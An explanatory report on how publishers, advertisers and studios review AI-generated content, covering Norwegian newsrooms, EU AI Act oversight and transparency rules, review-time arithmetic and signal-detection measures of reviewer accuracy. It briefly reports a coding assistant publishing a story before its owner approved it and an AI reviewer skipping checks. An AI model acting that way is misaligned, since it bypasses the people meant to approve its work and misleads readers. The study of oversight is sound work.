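# Human oversight and ethical codes for AI-generated creative and commercial content

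## What the safeguards are and where they apply

Publishers, advertisers, film studios and AI developers usually name human oversight and ethical codes as the two safeguards they use to keep AI-generated content honest. AI-generated content is text, images, sound or video that software produces in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Oversight here mostly means that a person checks the result before the public sees it. An ethical code is a written set of principles or rules that an organisation or trade body adopts voluntarily. Other safeguards include labels that tell the audience AI was used, contracts, and laws.

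Newsrooms vary a great deal in how much they check AI-generated content. Trattner's *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026) reports that at VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second AI model and a journalist check the headlines that a first model suggests, and in some newsroom set-ups an editor does too. Daily News is an American company that lets people start a local paper and fill it with AI-written articles about public meetings. In early December 2026, 11 of its 45 publications had no local editor, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*.

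### Three items on their way to the public

A newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision can mislead without containing a false sentence. On 20 October 2026 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 6–0 to keep its police in a statewide vehicle-theft task force, on condition that the police report back after six and twelve months on how the programme uses data from licence plate readers. Tucson Daily Brief's *Tucson council renews police vehicle-theft task force* (2026) reported both the vote and the condition. A summary that included only the vote would mislead readers, because a council member had pulled the item off the routine list over questions of surveillance.

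Nicholas De Leon, who built Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time, uses software that transcribes the streamed audio of a meeting and drafts a report from the transcript. He checks the draft against the transcript, edits it and approves it. This account comes from The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026). The source is weak in one respect, because its credited author is an AI system working under human editorial review, but it draws on correspondence with De Leon.

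Several people could stop a bad summary on a route like this, and they know very different things. The developer of the language model trains it and decides what it should refuse to write, but doesn't know what happened in Tucson. The author, meaning whoever chooses the source material and writes the prompt, sees the draft first. An editor can compare the draft with the record and change or reject it. The publisher decides whether items may go out without an editor and carries editorial responsibility, which means it answers legally and publicly for what appears. Once the summary is out, a search engine or social network can label it or take it down, a regulator can investigate, and readers or the council members can complain.

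A check is only as reliable as the source an editor compares the draft with. De Leon has said that his transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, so an editor who relied on the transcript alone would pass a mangled name as correct. A reporter who was in the room might catch it, but some papers now have fewer such reporters. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that when the American chain McClatchy laid off staff in September 2026 while turning to AI content, its cuts in Tacoma included the reporter who covered city hall. Two Norwegian papers use AI earlier in the reporting process. Their tool, Djinn, picks out possible stories from public documents and summarises them for journalists, who then verify the material and add context (Reuters Institute, *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025*).

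An advertisement with an AI-made presenter goes through different checks. Suppose a furniture chain orders a thirty-second video in which an AI-generated woman recommends a sofa. The developer of the video model can block prompts that ask for a celebrity's face. Someone at the advertising agency writes the prompt and chooses among the results. A creative director does the editor's work, and the client's lawyers may review the ad too. The furniture chain, whose name is on the ad, has the role the publisher had in Tucson. The broadcaster or social platform has more power here than it has over a newspaper's own website, since it can reject the ad before anybody sees it. Regulators can act if the ad misleads or lacks a legally required notice. Viewers can do little to help because they have no transcript to check the presenter's words against.

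The film script takes longest. A screenwriter might ask a language model for the second act of a thriller and then rewrite it. The developer can limit how much existing text the model reproduces. A script editor and a producer read the draft, followed by the director, the actors and the studio's lawyers. Hardly any of them will check whether the sentences are true, because the work is fiction, but they will want to know whether the plot copies a novel, whether the villain is recognisably a living person, and who wrote the script. Authorship is hard to establish, since perhaps only the screenwriter knows which lines came from the model. The studio acts as the publisher, and a streaming service as the platform. A regulator has little to do with a script, and the audience sees only the finished film, a year or two later.

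### What can go wrong

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* address the risks of misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. For newspapers, advertisers and studios, the harms are false statements, misleading advertisements, the use of a person's likeness or work without consent, and deception about where content came from.

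False statements are a familiar problem. De Leon told The Sam Ellis Show that his coding assistant put a feature on planned school closures online before he had approved it. The feature named a school that the district had already spared. The sofa advertisement misleads if its AI-generated presenter tells viewers that she has owned the sofa for a year. The EU has banned one misuse of people's likenesses outright. From December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate nude images of real people or edit the clothes out of existing photographs, according to the Council statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Deception about origin can be quite mild. Daily News credits its articles to a "business desk" or a "profiles desk", and a reader could easily picture a room with reporters in it, although the editions without an editor carry a notice that they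 are automated.

Close reading before publication can catch a false statement or an absurd sales claim. It helps much less with a stolen face or a borrowed plot, because the reviewer has to know whose it is and whether that person agreed, and can't learn either from the video. Even perfectly edited content can deceive people about its origin. An error-free summary of the Tucson vote still misleads a reader who believes that a reporter went to the meeting.

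### What counts as human review

Human review means that a person with relevant knowledge examines the substance of AI-made content and can change or reject it before publication. A proofreader who only fixes the commas in the Tucson summary has not examined its substance. Someone who knows nothing about the council may read every word and not notice that the summary leaves out the condition. A junior employee who can flag a problem but cannot stop publication has no power to reject the content. EU law gives human review a specific legal effect, and experiments show that reviewers miss a good deal.

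Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human oversight", the wider term, for the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They trace the popular phrase "human in the loop" to several fields in which the human had different jobs. In aviation the human's job was to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses that developers could use for further training. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have humans in the loop even if none of them reads what it publishes.

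Training on human feedback is the easiest of these to confuse with review. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. This may well make the model more careful about facts in general. But the raters finished before the Tucson council met, so none of them saw the summary. Training and review can overlap, since the corrections an editor makes while reviewing today's article may later be used by the developer to train next year's model.

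Supervising a system is also different from reviewing its output. In *Beyond the Principle*, Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) studied eight organisations that use generative AI and found three recurring arrangements. In some, the end users verify what the AI recommends. In others, people do the core work and the AI contributes at set checkpoints. In what they call AI-led workflows, the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and deal with exceptions. They argue that no one arrangement suits every task, which seems right, but in an AI-led workflow a given item may get no human review. For example, De Leon designed his morning roundup and can switch it off, but nobody reads the text before it goes out. At his video-game site, The Raytrace, he let software decide whether to email companies with questions, and two requests about the same story went to a game company's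 merchandise help desk. He then added checks for a press address, and emails that the model cannot decide about now stay in the drafts folder. That is sensible supervision, but some emails still go out without a person reading them.

Correction after publication comes too late to count as a safeguard. The Croatian publisher Tihomir Jauk corrected the day of death in an AI-assisted obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted him. The Norwegian news agency NTB withdrew a report after the telecoms company Telenor pointed out errors in it, according to the AI Incident Database. In both cases an outsider with a stake in the facts did the checking. A correction also reaches only some of the people who saw the mistake, and publishers don't always disclose it. De Leon's replacement for the school closures story went up at the same address with no note about the earlier version. Daily News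 scores each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but this doesn't count either, because an AI does the scoring, and only after publication.

### Codes, contracts and laws

An ethical code, a contract and a law can all contain the same sentence, such as "label every AI-made image". They differ in who can impose a consequence for a breach.

The organisation or trade body that adopted a code is responsible for enforcing it. Abridged, a local news site of the Californian public broadcaster PBS KVIE, tells its readers that it does not use generative AI to write its articles, newsletters or social media posts (Lillis, 2026, *A human being wrote this*). If a reporter there broke the rule, the management could act. If the management quietly dropped the rule, readers could complain or stop reading, but the policy itself would give them little other recourse. A trade body can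 reprimand or expel a member, but it cannot discipline a company that never joined.

When someone breaks a contract, the other party can impose the consequence. An AI developer can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms of use, and a studio can refuse to pay a writer whose work isn't what the contract promised. A union can enforce the terms it has negotiated for its members. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, recently ratified a contract with studios and streaming companies that it says adds protection against synthetic performers. People outside a contract usually cannot enforce it, so a viewer who feels cheated by a synthetic actor has no claim under the actors' agreement.

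When someone breaks a law, public authorities or courts impose the consequence, whether or not the offender ever agreed to the rule. New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since 9 June 2026, covers digitally made human figures that look real but are not recognisable as any actual individual. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an advertisement featuring one must say so conspicuously, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only to translate, and those for films, games and similar works that themselves feature synthetic performers throughout. SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter. The American Association of Advertising Agencies opposed it, arguing that it would burden brands and create uncertainty about compliance.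 For a national campaign, $5,000 is very little money, so the size of a penalty matters as well as who imposes it.

Some voluntary codes help companies comply with binding law. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content is voluntary, and a company can't be fined merely for declining to sign it, but the marking and labelling duties it covers are law. Signatories can use the code as a convenient way to prove compliance, while other companies must show that they comply by equally adequate means.

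### Where the EU's duty of human oversight applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. In nearly all cases, it therefore does not oblige newspapers and studios to check what their software writes.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Some oversight measures are built into the system, and others are carried out by the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the system professionally. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation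 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

High-risk systems are either AI embedded in certain regulated products or AI for specific stand-alone uses. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the stand-alone uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It does not list news writing, ordinary advertising or film scripts. The two closest entries cover systems that place targeted job advertisements and systems meant to influence an election or how people vote.

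The election entry is narrower than it sounds. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, analyses the Commission's draft guidelines. These include systems that target political advertisements and chatbots built to win support for a candidate, but exclude tools that generate campaign material, on the grounds that voters are not directly exposed to the tool. A little oddly, this means software that writes a candidate's arguments for a leaflet would not be high-risk, even though a chatbot making the same arguments would be. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules are not yet binding, as the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

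Article 50 is the part of the Act that covers ordinary content. It sets transparency rules and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must add machine-readable marks that let software recognise AI-made content, and a grace period for doing so ended on 2 December 2026. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if it has had no human review or editorial control. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, and the Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lexgo's *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations* (2026).

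If Europe's rules applied in Tucson, the council summary would need a label unless somebody had properly reviewed it. The sofa advertisement would need one if its presenter counts as a deepfake, which is open to interpretation because she is not a real person. The film script would probably not need one, since it is fiction and not yet a film. The rules that matter most to its writer are likely to be in a contract.

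## Review before publication: how it is organised and what it costs

Many newsrooms hope AI will save them time, but proper review takes time too. According to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, a study of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA found that time saved was the most common measure of success with AI, at 42%. Whether AI still saves time after review depends on who does the checking and how the publisher organises it.

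### From first draft to correction

The steps in a full workflow are, in order, generation, an automated pre-check, author review, editor review, sign-off and correction. Some publishers skip steps.

The choice of source material affects how hard AI-generated text is to check. At NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, journalists paste an article's web address into a tool built on OpenAI's technology. It returns a summary and three headlines (an ordinary one, one for search engines and a teaser for the front page), according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. The reviewer can compare all of these with an article that a journalist wrote. Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros, has used models for less tightly defined tasks since January 2026, including summarising documents, drafting stories and answering legal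 questions about access to records. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources allowed. The errors arose where the task was vague, the model had little context or nobody had decided where a person must check.

At VG, the second AI model does the automated pre-check, vetting the suggested headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the checking model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. This presumably spares journalists many bad suggestions, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected ones were fine or how many bad ones got through. The two models may also share blind spots.

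Fjell-Ljom uses an automated check for invented quotations. When the paper asked the model to summarise meeting minutes, the model several times included quotations, although the minutes contained none. The staff then had the model check the quotations in its own answer, which reduced the problem. Ordinary software could do much of the same job by searching the minutes for the quoted words. Vold writes that the paper prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever they are enough.

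Automated checks cost little compared with an editor's wages, but they can cost far more than generating the text they check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, two cheap models produced articles for about 0.1 US cents each, while checking one article using an AI fact-checker with web search cost over 20 cents. Automated review can also add expense without reducing errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a small AI model draft short financial briefs and a larger one review them. This cost 2.2 times as much as using the larger model alone and took 3.2 times as long, and no errors got through in either arrangement.

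Next, the author reads the draft against the source. NRK tells its journalists to do this line by line, because the model may invent things. An author who did the reporting can also notice what a summary leaves out, which is hard to do by checking only names and figures.

An editor may know things that the author doesn't. At the broadcaster TV2, a student intern used AI to help make a quiz that matched voters with parties before Norway's 2025 parliamentary election. One question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of the wealth tax use as an argument. The intern didn't know that, but an economics journalist who looked at the quiz did, and the phrase was removed. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), who interviewed staff at four large Norwegian news organisations for *The GenAI Catch-22*, point out that this check worked because the colleague had time to look, the intern trusted the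 colleague's judgement, and the newsroom still employed somebody who knew the subject. At the newspaper Dagbladet, the journalist who made a similar quiz didn't know whether the colleagues who checked it had used AI to do so. If they had, the same tool might have been used both to make the quiz and to check it.

Editors are also short of time. A former head of responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE told the Reuters Institute that the middle managers she asked to take on AI governance were already fully occupied with daily work. The Indian news organisation Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review, because reading it so closely was tiring them.

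Sign-off is the decision to publish. A newsroom can hold everything back until a person approves it, or publish everything unless a person steps in. The guidelines at all four Norwegian organisations required a person's approval and a clear notice on any exceptions. A person can't approve a chatbot's answers in advance, because the chatbot composes them while the reader waits. VG called its chatbot, HeiVG, a "non-editorial service", a sign that the paper could not fully vouch for the answers. It removed HeiVG in March 2026 after the chatbot drew too few users.

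Some errors will still get past review. In *KI i redaksjonen*, Patron (2026) argues that newsrooms must keep control of their AI tools after buying them, with clear responsibility, routines and openness about the errors that slip through. When a newsroom corrects an error, recording which checks it got past can also help find the weak point in the review. Other faults are visible only across many items. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, gives the example of a translation tool that overuses male pronouns, which an editor could detect across 10,000 texts but not in a single one.

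### Which arrangement suits which task

Ozturk and Hartzel link their three arrangements to six characteristics of the task, and describe how oversight fails when the arrangement doesn't suit the task. The Norwegian newsrooms give some idea of which arrangement suits which task.

Asking users to verify the AI's recommendations works when they can judge the result quickly. Headlines and short summaries are good candidates, since the journalist has just written the story. The TV2 quiz was a poor one, because the intern had to judge the positions of many parties on subjects she didn't know well.

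It seems safer for people to do the core work and use AI at set points when a job is mostly judgement or a mistake would be hard to see in the finished text. The journalist who made NRK's guide to the parties wrote the text and used AI only to condense and rephrase it. Fjell-Ljom similarly leaves the final decision to a person when a task requires journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or when an error would have serious consequences.

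AI-led workflows make the most sense for large numbers of similar items in which errors do little harm. NRK considered using AI to examine 10,000 TikTok videos for misleading claims during the election campaign. It settled for a simpler approach, partly because nobody could review 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand either.

A publisher that wants to release items without reading them first needs evidence that they are sound. Lijo estimates that a publisher would have to check about 300 drafts, all on the same kind of task, without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% contain one. A new version of the model would arguably restart the count. Fjell-Ljom has an advantage because it runs its model on its own machine, so the model changes only when the paper replaces it. Vold admits that the paper hasn't yet built tests it can rerun after each change.

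It is also hard to know in advance which items are harmless. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about policing, describes an incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. A newspaper summary can also matter more than it seems to if it is all that most people read.

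### What the Norwegian newsrooms report

Trattner asked three Norwegian organisations what their human checks cost: the AI unit of Schibsted Media, which owns VG and the regional daily Bergens Tidende (BT); BT itself; and Fjell-Ljom. None had measured it, but BT's development editor offered estimates. Trattner discloses that Schibsted Media and BT help fund the research centre he directs, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

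BT's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. For now the paper doesn't allow AI to write these stories, but AI does write a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks it, which the development editor thinks takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and an editor then spends another minute or two on it. Writing it by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. The development editor says they almost never contain invented facts, and as far as BT knows it has never published a critical mistake this way.

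Johanna Johansson of Schibsted's AI unit told Trattner that hallucinations, or invented facts, are "surprisingly common". Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general, while BT's editor was talking about a single narrow task, so both may be right. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a checker who knows the story may spot them faster, but he can't separate the two effects.

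BT is probably not typical. Two mentors from LLA, Norway's association of local newspapers, have visited about 60 newsrooms to advise on AI. In *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (Silvola, 2026), one of them said he had seen serious lapses along the way and that a local paper could lose its readers' trust over a single bad blunder.

Surveys of office workers report worse results than BT does. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved, leaving a net saving of around 60%. BetterUp and researchers at Stanford asked 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, and found that each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. Futurism reports that 40% had come across it and that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it. All of these figures rely on people's recollections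 and concern documents longer than a news summary.

### When AI drafting saves time

Whether AI drafting saves time comes down to simple arithmetic. A publisher saves time only if

checking time + (share needing repair × repair time) < writing time.

Suppose a BT reporter takes one minute to check an AI-generated summary, one summary in ten needs a three-minute repair, and writing a summary by hand takes four minutes. Using AI then takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 minutes per summary. If the checker hadn't worked on the story and needed six minutes to read it and check the summary, the average would be 6.3 minutes, which is longer than the reporter would take to write the summary by hand. These figures are illustrative. The reporter's checking and writing times and the repair rate lie within BT's estimates, while the three-minute repair and the six-minute check are assumptions.

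| Who checks | Checking | Average repair | Total | Writing by hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter who knows the story | 1 min | 0.3 min | 1.3 min | 4 min | saves 2.7 min |
| Slow reporter and slow editor | 4 min | 0.3 min | 4.3 min | 3 min | loses 1.3 min |
| Somebody new to the story | 6 min | 0.3 min | 6.3 min | 4 min | loses 2.3 min |

The middle row uses the least favourable end of each BT estimate and includes the editor's time. The saving disappears, although it would return if the editor also had to read summaries that reporters write by hand. The loss in the last row arises when a publisher replaces a reporter's four-minute job with a six-minute check by somebody else. AI might still save time for a newcomer to the story, who would have to read it before writing the summary by hand.

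Long documents show how much checking time matters. *GDPval* (2025), which describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, similarly adds up the model's time, an expert's review time and the time needed to redo failed work. Lijo restates its figures for GPT-5, since overtaken by newer OpenAI models. An expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 to review the model's attempt, and graders preferred the model's work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes all the rest, the average comes to about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Newer models fail less often, but if each review still takes 109 minutes, even a model that never failed could make this work at most about 3.6 times as fast.

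Lijo also counts the time spent writing the prompt and waiting for an answer, and the cost of errors that get through. Suppose that BT saves 2.7 minutes per summary but publishes one more error per hundred summaries than it would by hand. It then saves 270 minutes, or four and a half hours, for each extra error, so the AI saves time overall only if an error takes less than that to put right. Fixing a clumsy sentence takes far less time, but dealing with a libel claim takes far more.

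Counting errors also helps because review time alone can make a reviewer who barely looks seem very efficient. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer skipped checking in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no final briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment involved no people, but a review of "a few seconds" at BT could likewise mean that the reporter knows the story very well or is skimming.

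Counting the minutes spent on review also leaves out the effort of checking. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes the "verification burden" on workers who lose control over part of a task but remain responsible for all of it. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her point that a writer generally knows when a text is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error to find. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, have named the resulting mental fatigue "brain fry", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

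### Does careful review use up the saving?

Relins and Birks argue that an organisation can get the full saving promised from AI only by relaxing its oversight. Older AI tools gave the police a score or a possible match, and an officer judged whether it made sense given everything else the officer knew. A language model writes the whole analysis that a person would otherwise have written. Relins and Birks say a reviewer can find a mistake in it only by already knowing the right analysis, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or by working it out, which means doing the work again.

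BT is a counterexample to part of this. Its reporters already know what a good summary would contain, and by the paper's estimates they still save a few minutes, because reading a short text is quicker than writing one. At 2.7 minutes each, 15 to 20 summaries save the whole newsroom a modest 40 to 54 minutes a day. The saving also depends on the reporters knowing the stories from having reported and written them themselves.

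The argument is much stronger where AI does the reading as well as the writing. Someone checking an AI report of a council meeting that no reporter attended can look up each statement in the transcript fairly quickly. But to find out whether the report omits something important, such as the condition attached to the Tucson vote, they have to go through the whole transcript, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. Dagbladet's "quotation stories", short items based on other outlets' reporting, fall somewhere in between. Its AI manager says some reporters write three in an evening alongside their other work. They can easily check a draft against the original article, but that doesn't show whether the original was right.

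Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that AI will save time either. The journalist in charge of NRK's quiz, the most experienced quiz maker whom Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed, gave up on the AI tool after finding errors, some of them serious. Correcting its suggestions took him longer than doing the work himself. By the break-even rule, too many of them needed repair. NRK had already added parties and questions in the belief that AI would help, so he faced "an insane amount of work". That was in 2025, and newer models may do better.

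TV2's intern had the opposite experience. The tools saved time, but four or five errors remained in the quiz because she asked follow-up questions only when something looked wrong to her. Reisjå and Løvlie spoke to nine people, so their cases show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

Better tools can shorten the check. The intern preferred Google's NotebookLM to TV2's own system because it gave clear references to the party programmes. In an earlier experiment that MIT Sloan describes, moderate highlighting in AI-generated text led people to look harder for inaccuracies and omissions without slowing them down much. These tools help most with errors that are visible on the page, and the reader still has to be able to recognise a loaded phrase.

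Reisjå and Løvlie worry that fewer journalists will have the experience to catch AI errors. Newsrooms rely on such journalists, but people gain that experience by doing the tasks that AI is taking over. TV2 assigned its quiz to an intern because the political journalists had other priorities. The quiz makers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet had never made one before and had little experience of political journalism.

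## How to measure whether review works

When a publisher says that a person checked an article, readers don't learn how many mistakes that person would have caught. An editor who approves every draft after five seconds and one who finds nine errors in ten both count as "a human check".

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation meets the oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can have people oversee the system for a set time and count the bad outputs they detect and override. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation could meet every item and still catch very few bad outputs. Empirical tests show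 whether oversight works, but they take money and expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting. Newspapers and advertisers face the same choice when they test their own review.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends on four conditions, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient. The overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and identify what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. The paper is about high-risk systems, but its conditions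 suit an editor or the person who approves an advertisement quite well.

An editor has causal power if they can hold a story rather than only comment on it. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no difference a "pseudo-option", as distinct from an option that is real but unattractive. The person approving the sofa advertisement may face a booked broadcast slot and an impatient client. Refusing would be unattractive, but it is a real option unless the agency would run the ad anyway.

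To have epistemic access, the editor of the Tucson summary needs the transcript and some idea of why a condition on police data matters. The advertising approver needs the evidence for each sales claim and must know whether the presenter resembles a real woman and whether New York's notice rule applies. Seeing the draft first can also bias reviewers, because people tend to notice information that agrees with a system's answer. Sterz and colleagues therefore discuss having overseers form their own view before they see it.

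Exhaustion and boredom undermine self-control. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An editor with 80 AI-generated headlines is in a similar position. The approver sees fewer items, but may be looking at the fortieth version of the same ad.

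Reviewers are less willing to find problems when their other duties conflict with reviewing. An editor who must also meet a daily target for published stories has a reason to check them less carefully. The creative director who approves the sofa ad may have chosen its presenter, in which case rejecting the ad would mean rejecting their own work.

The four conditions help explain why a review fails, but they don't measure how many errors get through. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough.

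### Judging oversight by its results

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions but judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an editor who meets all four conditions is still ineffective if the newspaper prints as many false statements as before. The most demanding form of effective oversight, which they call synergy, also avoids the harm people cause by overruling correct outputs.

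Their framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, somebody corrects or blocks a single item, as the creative director does with the sofa ad. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many items and change the system, for example when a video model keeps producing faces like those of well-known actresses. In compliance oversight, somebody enforces laws and contracts. A publisher that measures only its editors could therefore miss a failure in another layer.

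Gaube and colleagues also split the reviewer's knowledge into three parts: whether the information is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The Tucson editor might have no transcript, skim past the condition, or read it and take it for a formality. A link to the transcript would solve only the first problem.

Researchers tried out a template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other, which could also happen with a reporter and an editor. The trials showed that people could use the template, but not that using it reduced harm.

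### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a signal from background noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a fault. The catch rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags as faulty.

Measuring H alone would be a mistake, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI.

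Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of strictness. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), they are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is zero for a proportion of one half, positive above that and negative below. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, and is zero for a reviewer who guesses. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an item. It is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

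Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, so H = 0.60 and F = 0.05. Then z(H) ≈ 0.253 and z(F) ≈ −1.645, so d′ = 0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.90 and c = −(0.253 − 1.645)/2 ≈ 0.70. The reviewer can tell sound items from faulty ones fairly well but lets doubtful items pass.

Asking this reviewer to be stricter would change c but not necessarily d′. With c at zero and d′ unchanged, the catch rate would rise to about 83% and the false alarm rate to about 17%. To catch more errors without rejecting more good work, the publisher has to raise d′, perhaps by giving the reviewer the transcript or more time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI models that oversee other AI systems' recommendations. A long, rigorous-looking list of steps might make errors harder to see, or it might make the overseer more likely to reject everything.

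How strict a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and what mistakes cost. Peh and colleagues give the best threshold as

(share sound ÷ share faulty) × (stakes of judging a sound item ÷ stakes of judging a faulty one).

The stakes are how much better it is to get an item right than to get it wrong. The threshold is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a faulty item than in a sound one before the reviewer should flag it. For the reviewer above, it is about 3.75. If 10% of items are faulty, the first ratio is 9, so this threshold is right when the stakes are 9 ÷ 3.75, or about 2.4, times as high for a faulty item as for a sound one. That might suit a clumsy headline, but it is far too lax for a possible libel.

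### How many errors get through

If this reviewer checks 200 items, of which 20 (10%) are faulty, the reviewer catches 12 faulty items, misses 8 and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 sound ones. A second reviewer with the same catch rate then checks the items the first one passed. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second misses 40% of the 8 remaining faulty items, or 3.2 on average. With k such reviewers, the average number of faulty items left is N × p × (1 − H)^k, where N is the number of items, p is the share that are faulty and H is the catch rate.

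The figure of 3.2 is too hopeful if the reviewers share blind spots. The 8 errors that the first reviewer missed are likely to be the hard ones, and a second reviewer will probably find them hard too. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses this effect for AI checkers. Han uses a single number, ρ, for the correlation between two verdicts on the same faulty item. If m is the average miss rate, the share of faulty items that pass two checks is

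m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.4 and ρ = 0, this gives the same 3.2 items as before. If ρ is 0.3, 4.6 faulty items remain, and if it is 0.5, 5.6 remain. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing and all 8 get through.

The gap grows with more checks. In one of Han's calculations, each check catches 70% of errors, ρ is 0.3 and half of the original answers are wrong. Assuming independence then understates the failure rate by a factor of 1.6 after two checks and 20 after five. These numbers come from a mathematical model, but the reasoning applies to people too. If three of the 20 faulty items leave out something that appears only in the transcript, reviewers who don't open the transcript will miss all three, however many reviewers there are.

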